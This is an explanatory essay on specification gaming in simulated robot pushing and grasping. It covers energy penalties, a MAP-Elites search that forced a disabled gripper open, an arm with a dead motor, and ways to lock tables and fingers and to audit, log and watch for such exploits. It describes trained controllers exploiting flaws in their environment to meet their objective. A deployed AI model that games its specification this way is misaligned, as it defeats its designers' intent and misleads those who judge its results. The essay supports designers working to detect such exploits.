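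### Charging for physical work

Song and colleagues offer a more general approach, which puts a price on the effort of moving things. Song, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness*, trained a simulated Fetch robot with its arm disabled to push boxes around a classroom with its body. For a box that slides without turning, they estimate the work in each step as

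$$
E = \mu m g\,\Delta x
$$

where $m$ is the box's mass, $\mu$ its friction coefficient with the floor and $\Delta x$ the distance it moved. A further term covers rotation. They scale the result to lie between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the lowest and highest values so far.

In one task, a 10-kilogram box sits on a floor with two bands, whose friction coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Pushing the box one metre takes about 20 joules on the first band and 78 on the second. The robot has to get the box to a region on the other band, and the reward includes a larger penalty for steps that take more work. In the other task, the robot can push either a 10-kilogram or a 50-kilogram box out of a circle, and the reward for success shrinks as the work increases. The policies trained with these penalties used clearly less energy and succeeded about as often as those trained without them. They also preferred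 the low-friction band and the lighter box, while the policies trained without penalties chose nearly at random. The evidence is fairly limited, with three random seeds for the friction task and ten random configurations for the mass task.

In FetchPush, the energy penalty would strongly favour pushing the block over moving the table if the table stood on a rough floor. With a half-kilogram block, a 20-kilogram table and friction coefficients of 0.5 throughout, pushing the block 8 centimetres takes about 0.2 joules. Sliding the table that far with the block on top takes about 8 joules, forty times as much.

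If the table runs on slide joints without friction, the advantage disappears, because the arm has to supply only the energy to set the table moving. Moving it 8 centimetres over two seconds, with an even acceleration and then an even deceleration, requires a peak speed of 0.08 metres per second and about 0.07 joules. Pushing the block takes more energy than that, so a penalty on the arm's work would encourage moving the table to carry the block. A hard jerk that brought the table to 1.8 metres per second would take more than 30 joules.

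It also matters which work the designer counts. Song and colleagues tested a version of the cost based on the robot's energy output and found that counting the energy spent pushing the object usually worked better. In their scenes the floor can't move, so an object's displacement in the world equals the distance it slides. On a movable table, the two distances can differ. If the formula covers only the block and measures $\Delta x$ in the world, the cost is the same for carrying and pushing. If it measures $\Delta x$ along the tabletop, the cost of carrying is zero because the block doesn't slide. The designer has to count the table's movement too, which requires knowing in advance that the table might move.

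In the mass task, the scaling also means that the penalty wouldn't favour pushing until the arm had succeeded by pushing at least once. Song and colleagues scale the cost of each success against the lowest and highest costs among the successes so far. If an arm had succeeded only by carrying, its lowest-cost carry would have a scaled cost of zero and would earn the full reward.

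## The disabled gripper that was forced open

The gripper experiment started with an arm that worked normally. Lehman and colleagues report that Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a large and varied collection of controllers that together could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They built it with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best controller it finds for each of many kinds of outcome. Some of the controllers grasped the box, and some launched it into a basket in front of the robot.

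In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily, and to only a limited set of places. But MAP-Elites found ways to force the fingers open by hitting the box, which the fingers then gripped firmly. The arm could carry the box to a broad range of positions, much as if the gripper still worked.

### A two-page abstract and a later anecdote

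This account is stronger evidence than the one-sentence summary of the moving table, because people who worked on the experiment helped to publish it. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for first-hand stories, received 90 submissions and published a collection of 32 anecdotes. Antoine Cully, Carlos Maestre and Stéphane Doncieux, who wrote the original paper with Ecarlat, also co-wrote the collection, but Ecarlat did not. The collection includes four snapshots of the movement and a link to a video.

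The original paper is *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*. Lehman and colleagues correctly date it to 2015 but list it under a workshop at the 2016 edition of IROS, a large robotics conference. The workshop was part of IROS 2015 and took place in Hamburg on 28 September that year. Cully's publication list at Imperial College London also dates the paper to 2015.

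The IROS 2015 Workshop's *Call for contributions* limited abstracts to two pages, which left little room for a second experiment. Lehman and colleagues cite Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) only for the arm with a working gripper, and give no citation for the follow-up with the disabled gripper. The follow-up therefore probably first appeared in print in Lehman and colleagues' collection. If so, a reference to "Ecarlat and colleagues (2015)" supports only the experiment with the working gripper.

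Lehman and colleagues don't name the robot or the simulator. They also don't report how the researchers disabled the gripper, how many controllers MAP-Elites tried, or how many forced the gripper open.

### What the gripper hit

The snapshots show the movement in four stages. The arm starts in its initial position with the gripper closed. It then pushes the box towards its own base. Next, it brings the gripper closer to the base and sweeps quickly across the table, which forces the fingers open, and they grasp the box. Finally, the arm carries the box to another position.

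The caption and the main text describe the sweep slightly differently. In the text, the arm hits the box with the gripper "in just the right way" to force the gripper open. The caption mentions the sweep across the table but doesn't identify what pushed the fingers apart. Both descriptions fit if the gripper struck the box while sweeping across the table. The box also ended up between the fingers, which is consistent with it having wedged them apart. Friction with the tabletop might have helped by dragging one finger back, but the caption doesn't specify whether the fingertips touched the table. Neither description has the arm banging its gripper on the table until it opens.

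The speed of the sweep probably mattered because the box was loose. When a gripper pushes a loose box slowly, the box slides away, and it can push back only as hard as its friction with the table allows. For a 100-gram box with a friction coefficient of 0.5, that is about 0.5 newtons. (These are illustrative values, not the experiment's.) If the gripper instead brings the box from rest to 1 metre per second in a hundredth of a second, the average force between them is

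$$
F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.01} = 10 \text{ N}
$$

which is about twenty times as much. Fingers that stayed shut in every slow push could still give way in a fast sweep. A researcher who tested the disabled gripper by nudging the box with it would have noticed nothing wrong.

The fingers must also have pressed inwards once they were apart, or the box would have dropped out. A motor pulling them towards their closed position would do this, as would any other springlike restraint.

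### How MAP-Elites builds its collection

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). MAP-Elites fills a grid with many solutions that differ in ways the researcher chose in advance, whereas most evolutionary algorithms used in engineering look for one very good solution.

The researcher makes that choice by picking a behaviour descriptor, the measured features of an outcome that the algorithm uses to sort controllers. The descriptor determines which behaviours count as new. According to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), researchers nearly always pick it by hand to suit the task.

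The goal that Lehman and colleagues describe implies a descriptor something like the box's final position, though they don't say so explicitly. Later experiments used similar descriptors. *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories* (Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) included the object's final position among its descriptors, and a ball-throwing task in *DREAM Architecture* (2020) used the point where the ball landed.

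Suppose the table is 60 centimetres square and the researcher divides it into 144 cells of 5 by 5 centimetres. The algorithm first runs a batch of random controllers in the simulator and stores each one in the cell where it leaves the box. If two controllers leave the box in the same cell, the algorithm keeps the one with the higher quality, which might mean the one that uses less energy.

After that, the algorithm repeats a short loop. It picks a stored controller at random, copies it and changes the copy slightly. It runs the changed copy, which we can call $x$, and finds the cell $c$ where the box ended up. If $A(c)$ is the controller already in that cell and $q$ measures quality, the rule is

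$$
A(c) \leftarrow x \quad \text{if } A(c) \text{ is empty or } q(x) > q(A(c))
$$

Otherwise it discards the copy. When the allotted number of trials runs out, the whole grid is the result.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a survey of these methods, reports that choosing parents at random works surprisingly well. *QDTraj* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to generate movements for robot arms that operate objects with moving parts, instead draws half of the parents from the best cells and half at random.

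Under this rule, a controller only has to outperform the one in its own cell, not the best one in the grid. If the cell is empty, the controller enters the grid however awkwardly it moves.

### Why the search would keep a forced grasp

Closed fingers can slide the box along the tabletop but can't pick it up. If the descriptor includes the box's height, and the grid extends 40 centimetres above the table in 5-centimetre layers of 144 cells each, there are 1,152 cells. Unless it is thrown, a pushed box stays in the bottom layer, so pushing can fill at most 144 cells. Any forced grasp that ends with the box in a higher layer fills a cell that pushing can't.

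The advantage is smaller if the descriptor covers only the horizontal position. A box held above the table then counts as being in the cell beneath it, where the grid may already contain a good push. Whether the forced grasp replaces the push depends on the quality measure, which Lehman and colleagues don't report. *DREAM Architecture* used low motor effort to measure quality for throwing a ball, and robustness to small disturbances for moving a joystick. A fast sweep that works only if the gripper hits the box at the right spot would probably do badly on both. Under such measures, forced grasps would stay in the grid mainly for positions that pushing can't reach, such as beyond the edge of the table.

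Once the grid contains one forced grasp, the algorithm can easily produce more. In Morel and colleagues' experiments, a controller consists mainly of three poses, which the arm reaches one third of the way through the movement, two thirds of the way through, and at the end. If the 2015 controllers had a similar form, changing only the final pose would move the box somewhere else without disturbing the grasp. Changing a push has less predictable results, because the gripper may hit the box at a different point and send it off at a different angle.

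Because the algorithm chooses parents at random, it copies forced grasps more often as they accumulate. With 144 pushes and one forced grasp in the grid, it copies the grasp once in every 145 draws on average. Once the grid also holds 144 forced grasps, it copies one of them in half of all draws. The ball-throwing experiment in *DREAM Architecture* suggests how much a search gains by building on earlier finds. A related algorithm, which adds a throw if no stored throw lands close by, collected about 14,500 different throws, while random trials produced about 1,100.

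A search for a single outcome could easily have missed the forced grasp. If the fitness function had measured how far the arm moved the box to the left, a first forced grasp that held the box close to where it started might have scored worse than a mediocre push and been discarded. Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites was much better at finding good solutions across the whole range of features than either an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or one that also encouraged diversity.

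The snapshots also suggest how the search could have arrived at the movement in steps. A controller that only pushed the box towards the base could have been kept in the grid for that alone, and a copy of it could then have added the sweep. This is a guess, because Lehman and colleagues describe only the finished movement.

### How surprising the discovery was

MAP-Elites would keep a forced grasp because of its grid, but it first had to find one. Grasping is hard to discover by trial and error even with a working gripper, and *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) still describes it as a difficult exploration problem. Morel, Doncieux and colleagues point out that most random controllers never touch the object.

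They also ran MAP-Elites itself 20 times on a simulated Baxter, a two-armed research robot, with a working gripper and a mug to pick up. It was generally unsuccessful. They suggest that the algorithm spread its trials too thinly because it picked parents at random and the descriptor was very large. The descriptor's 14 numbers gave the mug's final position, the gripper's orientation halfway through the movement, and the gripper's position and orientation when it first touched the mug. Their own method, which treats these as four separate descriptors and selects for novelty in each, found about 13,000 successful grasps per run on the same robot.

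This result is consistent with the gripper anecdote, because a small box differs from a mug and a descriptor based on the box's location needs only two or three numbers. But it means MAP-Elites can't be relied on to find grasps, so the researchers had good reason to be surprised when it found them with a disabled gripper.

A forced grasp is simpler than a normal one in one respect, though, because nothing has to time it. The fingers press on the box as soon as it is between them. Morel and colleagues' controllers need an extra number that sets when the gripper closes, and the fingers miss the object if that moment is wrong.

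### An arm with a dead motor

Lehman and colleagues follow the gripper story with an older one they consider similar. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen, both co-authors of the collection, were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 reach a target point in mid-air. After someone modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long to produce a successful controller.

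The researchers watched the arm and found that its main motor no longer worked, so it could not turn directly towards a distant target. The evolved controllers instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia swung the whole robot round a little. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

The slow turn and the quick return must have had different effects, or the robot would have ended each cycle facing the way it began. Friction in the unpowered joint is a likely explanation, since it could have held the body still during the slow turn but not against the larger forces of the quick return. The arm described above that jerks a table out from under a block would exploit the same difference between slow and quick movements.

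In both experiments, a joint that the controller could not command was still able to move, and a fast movement of the rest of the arm supplied the force. Moriarty and Miikkulainen wanted the arm to reach its target and did not know that the motor was dead, whereas Ecarlat and colleagues had disabled the gripper deliberately.

The faults would also have affected the results differently. OSCAR-6 learned so slowly that the researchers had a reason to look at it. A gripper that opens when it should not improves the results, because the grid fills with places the arm was not expected to reach. A researcher hoping for variety might have accepted the improvement as real.

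### Whether the case is specification gaming

Lehman and colleagues write that the forced grasps undermined "the experimenters' intent", so the case seems to be specification gaming by DeepMind's definition. The researchers had set up a task for an arm that could not grasp, but the search found controllers that made it grasp. The specification includes the simulated environment, so a gripper that opens under impact is a flaw in the specification.

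The researchers wanted controllers that moved the box to many different places, and the forced grasps did that. In the Lego task, by contrast, the designers wanted a stack, and the arm received its reward without building one. The fault here lay in the restriction on the gripper, and no better measure of the box's position would have excluded the forced grasps.

Lehman and colleagues classify the gripper case as "unintended debugging", their category for exploited bugs, rather than as a misspecified fitness function.

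OSCAR-6 fits that category well, since nobody knew about the bug that was its dead motor. So does another of its cases, from the video game NERO, in which players placed walls to teach simulated robots to go around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them up the walls. The gripper resembles the walls because in both cases the designers relied on a physical barrier that did not hold. But nobody has identified a bug in the arm's simulator. A real gripper's fingers can also stay shut under a light load and open under a blow, so the simulated physics may have been sound. The designers may simply have been wrong to assume that disabling the gripper would keep it shut.

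One case that Lehman and colleagues list among results that exceeded expectations also used MAP-Elites. A team led by Cully wanted a six-legged robot to learn many gaits, so that it could still walk after damage. The descriptor was the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and the team assumed that no controller could fill the cell for 0% contact on all six feet. The search found one that flipped the robot onto its back and made it walk on its elbows.

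Lehman and colleagues treat the elbow walk as legitimate and the forced grasp as exploiting a bug, although the researchers had thought both movements impossible. The difference is that the walking robot kept to its restriction, whereas the gripper's fingers opened when they were supposed to stay shut. The robot's feet stayed off the ground after the first few tenths of a second, which the measurement ignored, and nobody had ruled out walking on elbows.

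How much that matters depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper, which Lehman and colleagues don't explain. If they wanted to know how well an arm could cope with a broken gripper, the forced grasp is an excellent answer, in the same category as the elbow walk. But if they wanted a collection of pushing movements, none of the forced grasps should be in the grid. The remark about the experimenters' intent favours the second purpose. If that was the purpose, the forced grasp is specification gaming in DeepMind's broad sense, caused by an error in the physical model rather than in the objective.

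For that purpose, the researchers could have kept the descriptor and the quality measure unchanged, recorded the gap between the fingers throughout each trial, and refused to store any controller that widened it. But they would have had to suspect that the gap could change. A grid that records only the box's final position would not show how the box got there. Lehman and colleagues' general advice is to watch simulated solutions regularly, which is how Moriarty and Miikkulainen discovered their dead motor.

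## What makes a part of the scene fixed or disabled

The designers apparently expected the table to stay in place and the gripper to stay closed. A designer can hold a part still in several ways, but most work only up to a certain force. Below that force the part looks fixed, so it can pass a casual check and still move when a trained arm pushes harder.

### Holding a table still

Take a 20-kilogram table, an arm that can push it sideways with 50 newtons, and an attempt that lasts two seconds. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other forces and masses below unless they come from a named source.)

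The weakest safeguard is simply to assume that tables don't move. If the table runs on slide joints without friction or damping, any force moves it. A steady force $F$ moves a mass $m$ in time $t$ by

$$d = \frac{F t^2}{2m}$$

so a push of 1 newton moves this table 10 centimetres in one attempt.

A very large mass shortens that distance but never reduces it to zero. A 50-newton push still moves a 2,000-kilogram table 5 centimetres, which is FetchPush's entire tolerance. The table would need a mass of 100 tonnes to stay within 1 millimetre. It would also keep drifting after the arm stopped pushing, because nothing would slow it down.

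Friction is better because it sets a force threshold, about 98 newtons for the 20-kilogram table in the earlier example. More mass raises the threshold, so a 2,000-kilogram table on the same floor would withstand about 9,800 newtons. But the threshold depends on how hard the table presses on the floor, so an arm that hooked a finger under the edge and lifted half the table's weight would halve it. MuJoCo also supports dry friction inside a joint, which doesn't depend on the table's weight, so lifting wouldn't reduce it.

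A designer can also leave the joints in place and add a constraint that holds the table to the floor. In MuJoCo this could be a weld, the kind of constraint that pulls the Fetch gripper towards its marker. MuJoCo allows soft constraints, so a weld can behave like a stiff spring. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a push of 50 newtons shifts the table by 5 millimetres, and a push of 500 newtons shifts it by 5 centimetres.

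When the arm lets go, the table springs back, and the block slips on it if the arm was pushing hard enough. On release, the table accelerates at roughly the force divided by its mass. Above 98 newtons, that is more than 4.9 metres per second squared, too fast for friction to carry the block along if the coefficient between them is 0.5. An arm could therefore drag the table slowly towards the target, let go, and leave the block further along the tabletop. A program can also switch a weld off, after which only whatever else is holding the table keeps it in place.

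The only way to fix the table so that no force can move it is to remove every joint between it and the world. In MuJoCo, the designer does this by deleting the joints from the scene file.

PyBullet, another widely used physics engine, uses mass for the same purpose. According to robobe, a set of tutorial notes on PyBullet, a body with a mass above zero is dynamic, and one with a mass of zero is static. Lowering a table's mass to 0.001 would therefore make it easier to move, whereas setting it to exactly zero would fix it in place.

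Code can still move a static body by writing a new position for it. PyBulletFleet, a package that simulates groups of robots, moves zero-mass robots this way, without a physics step. This is harmless if only the reset code does it, but a designer should check that none of the policy's actions can also write a static body's position.

A static table also has a drawback. It never shifts, however hard the arm presses, so a policy can learn to press on it with far more force than a real table would withstand. If the policy will run on a real robot, the designer needs to record or limit the contact force.

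### What current packages assume

With a package's default settings, one function may create a fixed table and another a loose robot. Simulately's *getting started* explains that PyBullet's function for loading a robot leaves the base free when useFixedBase is false and makes it static when the setting is true. Its example loads the robot with a free base, which suits a robot on wheels but not an arm that should stay fixed beside a table.

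PyBulletFleet's *Tutorial 1* describes a similar option that pins a robot's base to the world frame. In this package, an ordinary object built from a mesh has a default mass of zero, so it doesn't respond to forces. A robot usually takes its mass from its model file, so it is dynamic by default.

SAPIEN, a simulator used for manipulation research, also has a setting that fixes the robot's base, and SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation* turns it on before loading the arm. RoboTwin, a package of tasks for two-armed robots, builds its scenes in SAPIEN. In D-Robotics' copy of the RoboTwin code, the function that creates a table has a parameter called is_static, which is true by default.

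panda-gym is a set of PyBullet tasks modelled on the Fetch tasks. According to panda-gym's *PyBullet Class*, its table function creates "a fixed table" and has parameters for size, position and friction but not for mass. The functions for boxes, cylinders and spheres all require a mass. A designer can't loosen the table by mistyping a number, but somebody who builds a table out of boxes loses that protection.

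Nobody seems to have published a report in 2025 or 2026 of a trained policy moving a fixture or forcing a locked joint.

### Disabling a gripper

Fingers are harder to fix in place than a table because they normally have joints and motors, and a designer may want to reuse the same robot model later with a working gripper.

The obvious way to disable a gripper is to stop sending it commands, but the effect depends on the motor. MuJoCo's springlike motor, described earlier, pulls the finger towards position $u$, so leaving the control number at zero still pulls the finger towards position zero. A motor whose force is proportional to $u$ exerts no force at zero and leaves the finger free to move. In PyBullet, joints often start with a default motor switched on, and robobe warns that this motor may act to hold the joint's position or speed. The designer may therefore not know whether an uncommanded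 finger is loose or fairly stiff.

Setting the motor's force to zero leaves the finger looser than a default motor would, because only friction, damping and the finger's inertia then resist a push. The notes from robobe use this setting to make a joint move naturally. It is the wrong setting if the designer wanted a gripper that couldn't open, since a slow push might be enough to open it.

Another method is to command the closed position and let the motor hold it. robobe's *links and joints* explains that PyBullet's motors reach a target value if their maximum force and the other constraints allow it. panda-gym's *Custom robot* tells designers to define a maximum force, usually found in the robot's technical specifications, for every joint they want to control. A finger held this way will open if something pushes it in the opening direction with more than the maximum force.

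That limit can be surprisingly low. *Hand-E Robotiq Gripper in MuJoCo* describes a user's model of a commercial two-fingered gripper. The fingers reached their commanded positions well but exerted only about 0.8 newtons against an obstacle, a weakness that would not have been visible when they opened and closed in empty space.

A program can also write the closed position into the simulation at regular intervals, but the finger can move between writes. If the program resets the position after every 0.002-second simulation step, a finger moving at 1 metre per second opens by 2 millimetres before each reset. If the program resets it only once per action, with 25 actions per second, the same finger can open by 4 centimetres. If the program resets the position but not the speed, the finger is still moving outwards when the next step begins.

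Direct resets cause a different problem when something is between the fingers. panda-gym's *Robot* warns that setting joint positions can "induce collisions". If a box was holding the gripper open, the program may place a finger inside the box. The engine will then push the two apart, possibly hard enough to throw the box.

The choice between motors and resets isn't always visible in the task code. In PyBulletFleet, the same joint command uses motor torques if the robot has mass and writes joint positions directly if its mass is zero. Changing the mass from zero to a positive value could therefore let a strong force hold open fingers that no force could hold open before.

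Deleting the finger joints makes the fingers part of the hand, so no force can change the gap between them. The designer has to make sure the fingers are closed in the model file, and needs a second version of the robot for tasks that involve grasping. Any code that reads the finger positions will also need changing.

A message that the gripper is locked doesn't show which method a program uses to lock it. myGym, another training package, prints "Setting gripper joints to fixed values" when a task doesn't control the gripper, but the only lines after the message in that function are commented out. If the package does fix the fingers, it does so elsewhere.

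The gripper that opened under impact must still have had joints in its fingers. If the motor's force had been cut, nothing would have pressed the fingers against the box, unless the model also contained a spring. A motor holding the joint's speed at zero wouldn't have pulled them together again. Most likely, the motor was still being commanded to the closed position with limited force, although this is an inference from the gripper's behaviour.

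### How a blow beats a holding force

Suppose a motor holds a finger shut with 10 newtons. The arm swings the gripper into something solid at 1 metre per second and stops in a hundredth of a second. Only part of the arm's inertia acts at the point of contact, and engineers call that part the effective mass. If it is 0.5 kilograms, the average force is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta v}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.01} = 50 \text{ N}$$

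Part of the force may act along the arm and part may push the finger open, for instance because the fingertip slopes. If half of the 50-newton force pushes the finger open, that 25 newtons exceeds the 10-newton holding force, so the finger starts to open. These numbers are illustrative, because no impact speed or holding force has been published for the 2015 experiment or its follow-up.

The average force here is five times that in the earlier example because the loose 100-gram box in that example moved ahead of the gripper. The gripper would stop abruptly only if the box were heavy or wedged against something, such as the robot's base.

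Under the same assumptions, the finger stays shut if the arm hits at less than 0.4 metres per second, or if the gripper takes longer than 0.025 seconds to stop, which is likely when the arm presses gently or the surface is soft. These limits use average forces. The force in a real collision peaks above its average, so a collision somewhat slower or more gradual than these limits could still move the finger a little. With the 0.8-newton gripper from the MuJoCo discussion, a speed of just over 3 centimetres per second would be enough to move the finger.

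Starting to open isn't the same as opening far enough to grasp a box. The moving mass has an energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m_{\text{eff}}\,v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1^2 = 0.25 \text{ J}$$

Pushing one finger back by 2 centimetres against 10 newtons takes 0.2 joules, so the blow's 0.25 joules would be enough if almost no energy went elsewhere. Opening two such fingers by 2 centimetres each would take 0.4 joules, which is more than the blow supplies. The arm's motors can add energy if they keep driving the gripper forwards, and doubling the speed would quadruple the blow's energy to 1 joule. A designer who tests a locked gripper should therefore use the fastest movement the policy can command and keep pushing after contact.

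### The locked fingers in FetchPush and panda-gym

The locked fingers in FetchPush still have joints, as did the gripper that opened under impact. Farama's list of observations includes the displacement and speed of both finger joints.

*【openai_ros】10*, a post about training a Fetch robot through the robot software ROS, includes a version of the Fetch code in which a setting called block_gripper controls whether the fingers are locked. The same robot can therefore have a working gripper in another task.

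Farama's documentation doesn't specify what the program does to the fingers when the setting is on. It may hold them shut with a motor, reset their positions, or do both. If it only uses a motor, the fingers would have the same weakness as the gripper in the impact example. If it resets them once per action, or 25 times a second, a blow could push them apart for at most 0.04 seconds. A box caught between them would then be more likely to fly out than to stay there while the arm carried it.

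The policy's observations may also fail to show whether the fingers opened, because the environment returns only one observation per action. If it resets the fingers just before taking the observation, they will appear shut even if they opened during the action. To find out, an engineer has to strike the gripper against something and read both finger joints after every simulation step.

panda-gym's lock leaves less for the policy to see. Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021), in *panda-gym*, describe push and slide tasks in which the gripper is "blocked closed". They leave the finger command out of the action, which has three numbers instead of the four in their grasping tasks. They also leave the gap between the fingers out of the observation. If a blow opened the fingers, the policy would have no direct measurement of it, although it could still discover that some fast movements made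 the cube follow the hand.

In panda-gym, the gripper lock is also a setting, and it is off by default. Anyone who builds a new push task with the same robot gets a working gripper unless they turn the lock on. The documentation doesn't explain how the lock works. If the blocked fingers remain under motor control, a blow has to exceed the finger joints' maximum force to open them. The program can measure the gap between the fingers even when the policy can't, so a few lines of code would be enough to check whether they have opened.

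The fixed table and locked gripper don't seem to make pushing hard to learn. In tests by Gallouédec and colleagues, DDPG with hindsight experience replay reached a 100% success rate on the push task after about 30,000 actions, across 21 runs with different random seeds.

### Objects lighter than air

Physical parameters can also be wrong in a widely used scene. Pusher is a standard task in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's successor to OpenAI Gym. A simulated arm has to push a cylinder to a goal position. According to the version history in the Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, version 5 fixed a bug by raising the cylinder's density above that of air.

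Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. A cylinder 10 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres tall, for example, would have a mass of about 0.9 grams at that density, compared with about 785 grams at the density of water. The slightest contact would send the lighter cylinder off at high speed. The version history doesn't mention any policy that exploited the error, but anyone who trained an arm on an earlier version trained it to push an object with almost none of the normal inertia.

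*Realism of default rigid body properties?*, a post on chip maker NVIDIA's forum, describes an opposite case. A user of the company's simulator found a cube about 4.5 centimetres wide that appeared to weigh 240 kilograms, and asked how the robot could be picking it up. If the figure was right, the cube was more than a hundred times as dense as osmium, the densest metal. The user suspected that the units might be grams. Either way, the problem wasn't apparent from the robot's successful lift.

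The mass of the block also affects what happens to a movable table. Suppose the arm pushes the block horizontally with force $F$, and the table slides freely. The block and table move together as long as

$$F \le \mu m_b g\,\frac{m_b + m_t}{m_t}$$

where $m_b$ is the mass of the block, $m_t$ the mass of the table and $\mu$ the friction coefficient between them. With a half-kilogram block, a 20-kilogram table and $\mu = 0.5$, the limit is about 2.5 newtons. A firmer push slides the block across the table. With a 50-kilogram block, the limit is about 860 newtons, so almost any push moves the table too.

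galilai-group's *gymnasium robotics* lists settings for varying the Fetch tasks, including a block mass from 0.01 to 50 kilograms. A heavy block on a static table would simply be hard to push, but if the table could slide freely, a policy that had learned only ordinary pushing would start moving the table.

In Pusher, the goal stays permanently at one position with zero velocity, according to Farama Foundation, but the list of observations includes two slide joints for it, as it does for the object that the arm has to move. The reward falls as the distance between the object and the goal grows, so if the arm could push the goal towards the object, that would raise the reward as much as pushing the object towards the goal. This can't happen if the goal is a marker that other bodies pass through. A designer who copied the scene and turned on collisions for the marker could make it possible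 without changing anything else.

### Auditing a scene

A designer can check for these possibilities before training with the tests in the table below, which measure what the simulator does. Reading the scene file comes first because it shows which joints exist, but it doesn't show how far a soft constraint gives or what the program changes while it runs.

| Part of the scene | Assumption | Test | Remedy |
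|---|---|---|---|
| Table | It stays where it is | Press, drag and strike it from each side, and record its position and angle | Delete its joints and those of any body it is attached to; in PyBullet, set its mass to zero |
| Robot base | It stands in the intended place and can't slide | Compare its world position with the intended one after a reset and during a hard push | Fix the base when loading the robot |
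| Target marker | Nothing can push it, and it shows the target that the reward uses | Push an object through it, and compare its position with the stored goal | Turn off its collisions and place it from the stored goal |
| Fingers | They stay shut | Strike a box and the table's edge at full speed, and read the gap after every simulation step | Delete the finger joints with the fingers closed |
| Object mass | It suits the object's size and material | Divide mass by volume, and measure the force needed to start the object moving | Set the mass explicitly and reject implausible densities |
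| Reset state | Every attempt starts as intended | Disturb everything that moves, reset, and compare all positions and speeds with the intended values | Save a complete starting state and restore it before placing the object and target |

A fixed base can still be in the wrong place. In *Position of robotic arm base in gymnasium-robotics' fetch environments off center*, a user of version 3 of the reaching task reports that the base looked misplaced and might put some goals out of reach. The user noticed this because the picture looked different from the one in the documentation. The problem resembles the reset fault that Farama corrected in version 4.

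### Scripted pushes

The simplest way to run most of these tests is to script the arm's movements, which requires no training. A loop in code from Google Research steers the Fetch gripper towards the block by repeatedly commanding a displacement along the line between them. A designer could aim a similar loop at the table's edge or the robot's base and keep commanding movement after contact.

Trying every combination of six places, four directions and three speeds takes 72 attempts, or 144 simulated seconds at two seconds each. Plappert and colleagues' training runs of 4.75 million actions lasted about 53 simulated hours, so the attempts add negligible computing time.

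The script's main drawback is the time it takes the designer, and it finds only the weaknesses it tests. Applying random forces directly to the table and fingers tests movements the designer wouldn't think of, but the arm may be unable to trigger some of the weaknesses this exposes. A script also can't cover every combination of movements that a policy finds over tens of thousands of attempts, so some checks have to continue during training.

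### Logging what shouldn't move

A program can record the starting position and orientation of every supposedly fixed body, then store the largest change during each attempt. PyBullet makes these values easy to read, and panda-gym has functions for both. For the gripper, the program can store the largest gap between the fingers.

A run of 4.75 million actions contains 95,000 attempts of 50 actions each, so storing one number per body per attempt takes very little space. Reading the positions after each simulation step takes more computing time than reading them after each action, but it reveals when a finger opens and shuts between observations.

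The designer has to set how far a fixed body can move before the log raises an alarm. A static table should not move, so any displacement larger than a rounding error is a fault. A welded table may shift by a millimetre in ordinary use, so the designer has to decide how much movement is acceptable. Logging every body except the arm and the block is safer than listing the fixed bodies by hand, because a designer is likely to leave out the ones that seem too obvious to check.

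### Ending an attempt when something moves

The environment can end the attempt when a violation occurs instead of only recording it. This keeps the policy from collecting reward after it has moved the table, but in FetchPush it could encourage the policy to move the table. Under the sparse reward, a full attempt without success totals −50, but an attempt that ends after 10 steps because the table moved totals only −10. A policy that can't yet push the block would therefore score higher by moving the table as soon as possible.

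The designer can remove this incentive by subtracting 1 from the reward for every step that remains when the attempt ends. Another way is to have the training algorithm treat the ending as a truncation, which is Farama's term for stopping an attempt because time has run out, rather than as a termination. FetchPush only truncates attempts. After a termination, the critic counts future reward as zero, which is the best possible value in a task where rewards are never positive. If the attempt is truncated instead, a correctly written algorithm estimates future reward as if the attempt had continued. Stopping early then brings neither a benefit nor a penalty, so the policy may keep moving the table unless the reward also discourages it.

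If the arm has already moved the block by dragging the table, hindsight experience replay can relabel those steps as successes even though the environment stopped the attempt. Discarding the whole attempt prevents this but loses data. With a loose table, random presses early in training might spoil most attempts, which would slow learning. If the task doesn't need a movable table, fixing it in place wastes less data.

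A check at the start of an attempt has fewer side effects. The code from Google Research tests whether the block's height is below 0.4 metres, which means it has fallen off the table. If so, the program prints a message and resets again, which loses no training data. But this works around the fault without showing its cause, so somebody still has to notice if the message appears too often.

### Watching the arm

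Videos can reveal faults that nobody thought to log. Watching all 95,000 attempts of that run would take about 53 hours, so a random sample is more practical. If the arm moves the table in 1% of attempts, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one such attempt, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. The 300 clips would take ten minutes to watch at normal speed. A viewer should also watch the highest-scoring attempts, since an exploit that greatly raises the score will probably be more common among them.

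The camera should stay still relative to the world and show part of the floor or a wall, so that any movement of the table is visible against it. The gripper's fingers are harder to see because the arm and block often hide them. galilai-group lists a setting that makes the robot's body translucent.

The impact can also be too brief to see on video. In the example it lasts 0.01 seconds, but a video with one frame per action shows the scene only every 0.04 seconds, so the fingers could be shut in one frame and around the box in the next. Rendering every simulation step solves this but produces 20 times as many frames, so it makes sense to do it only for attempts in which the log shows that something moved or opened.
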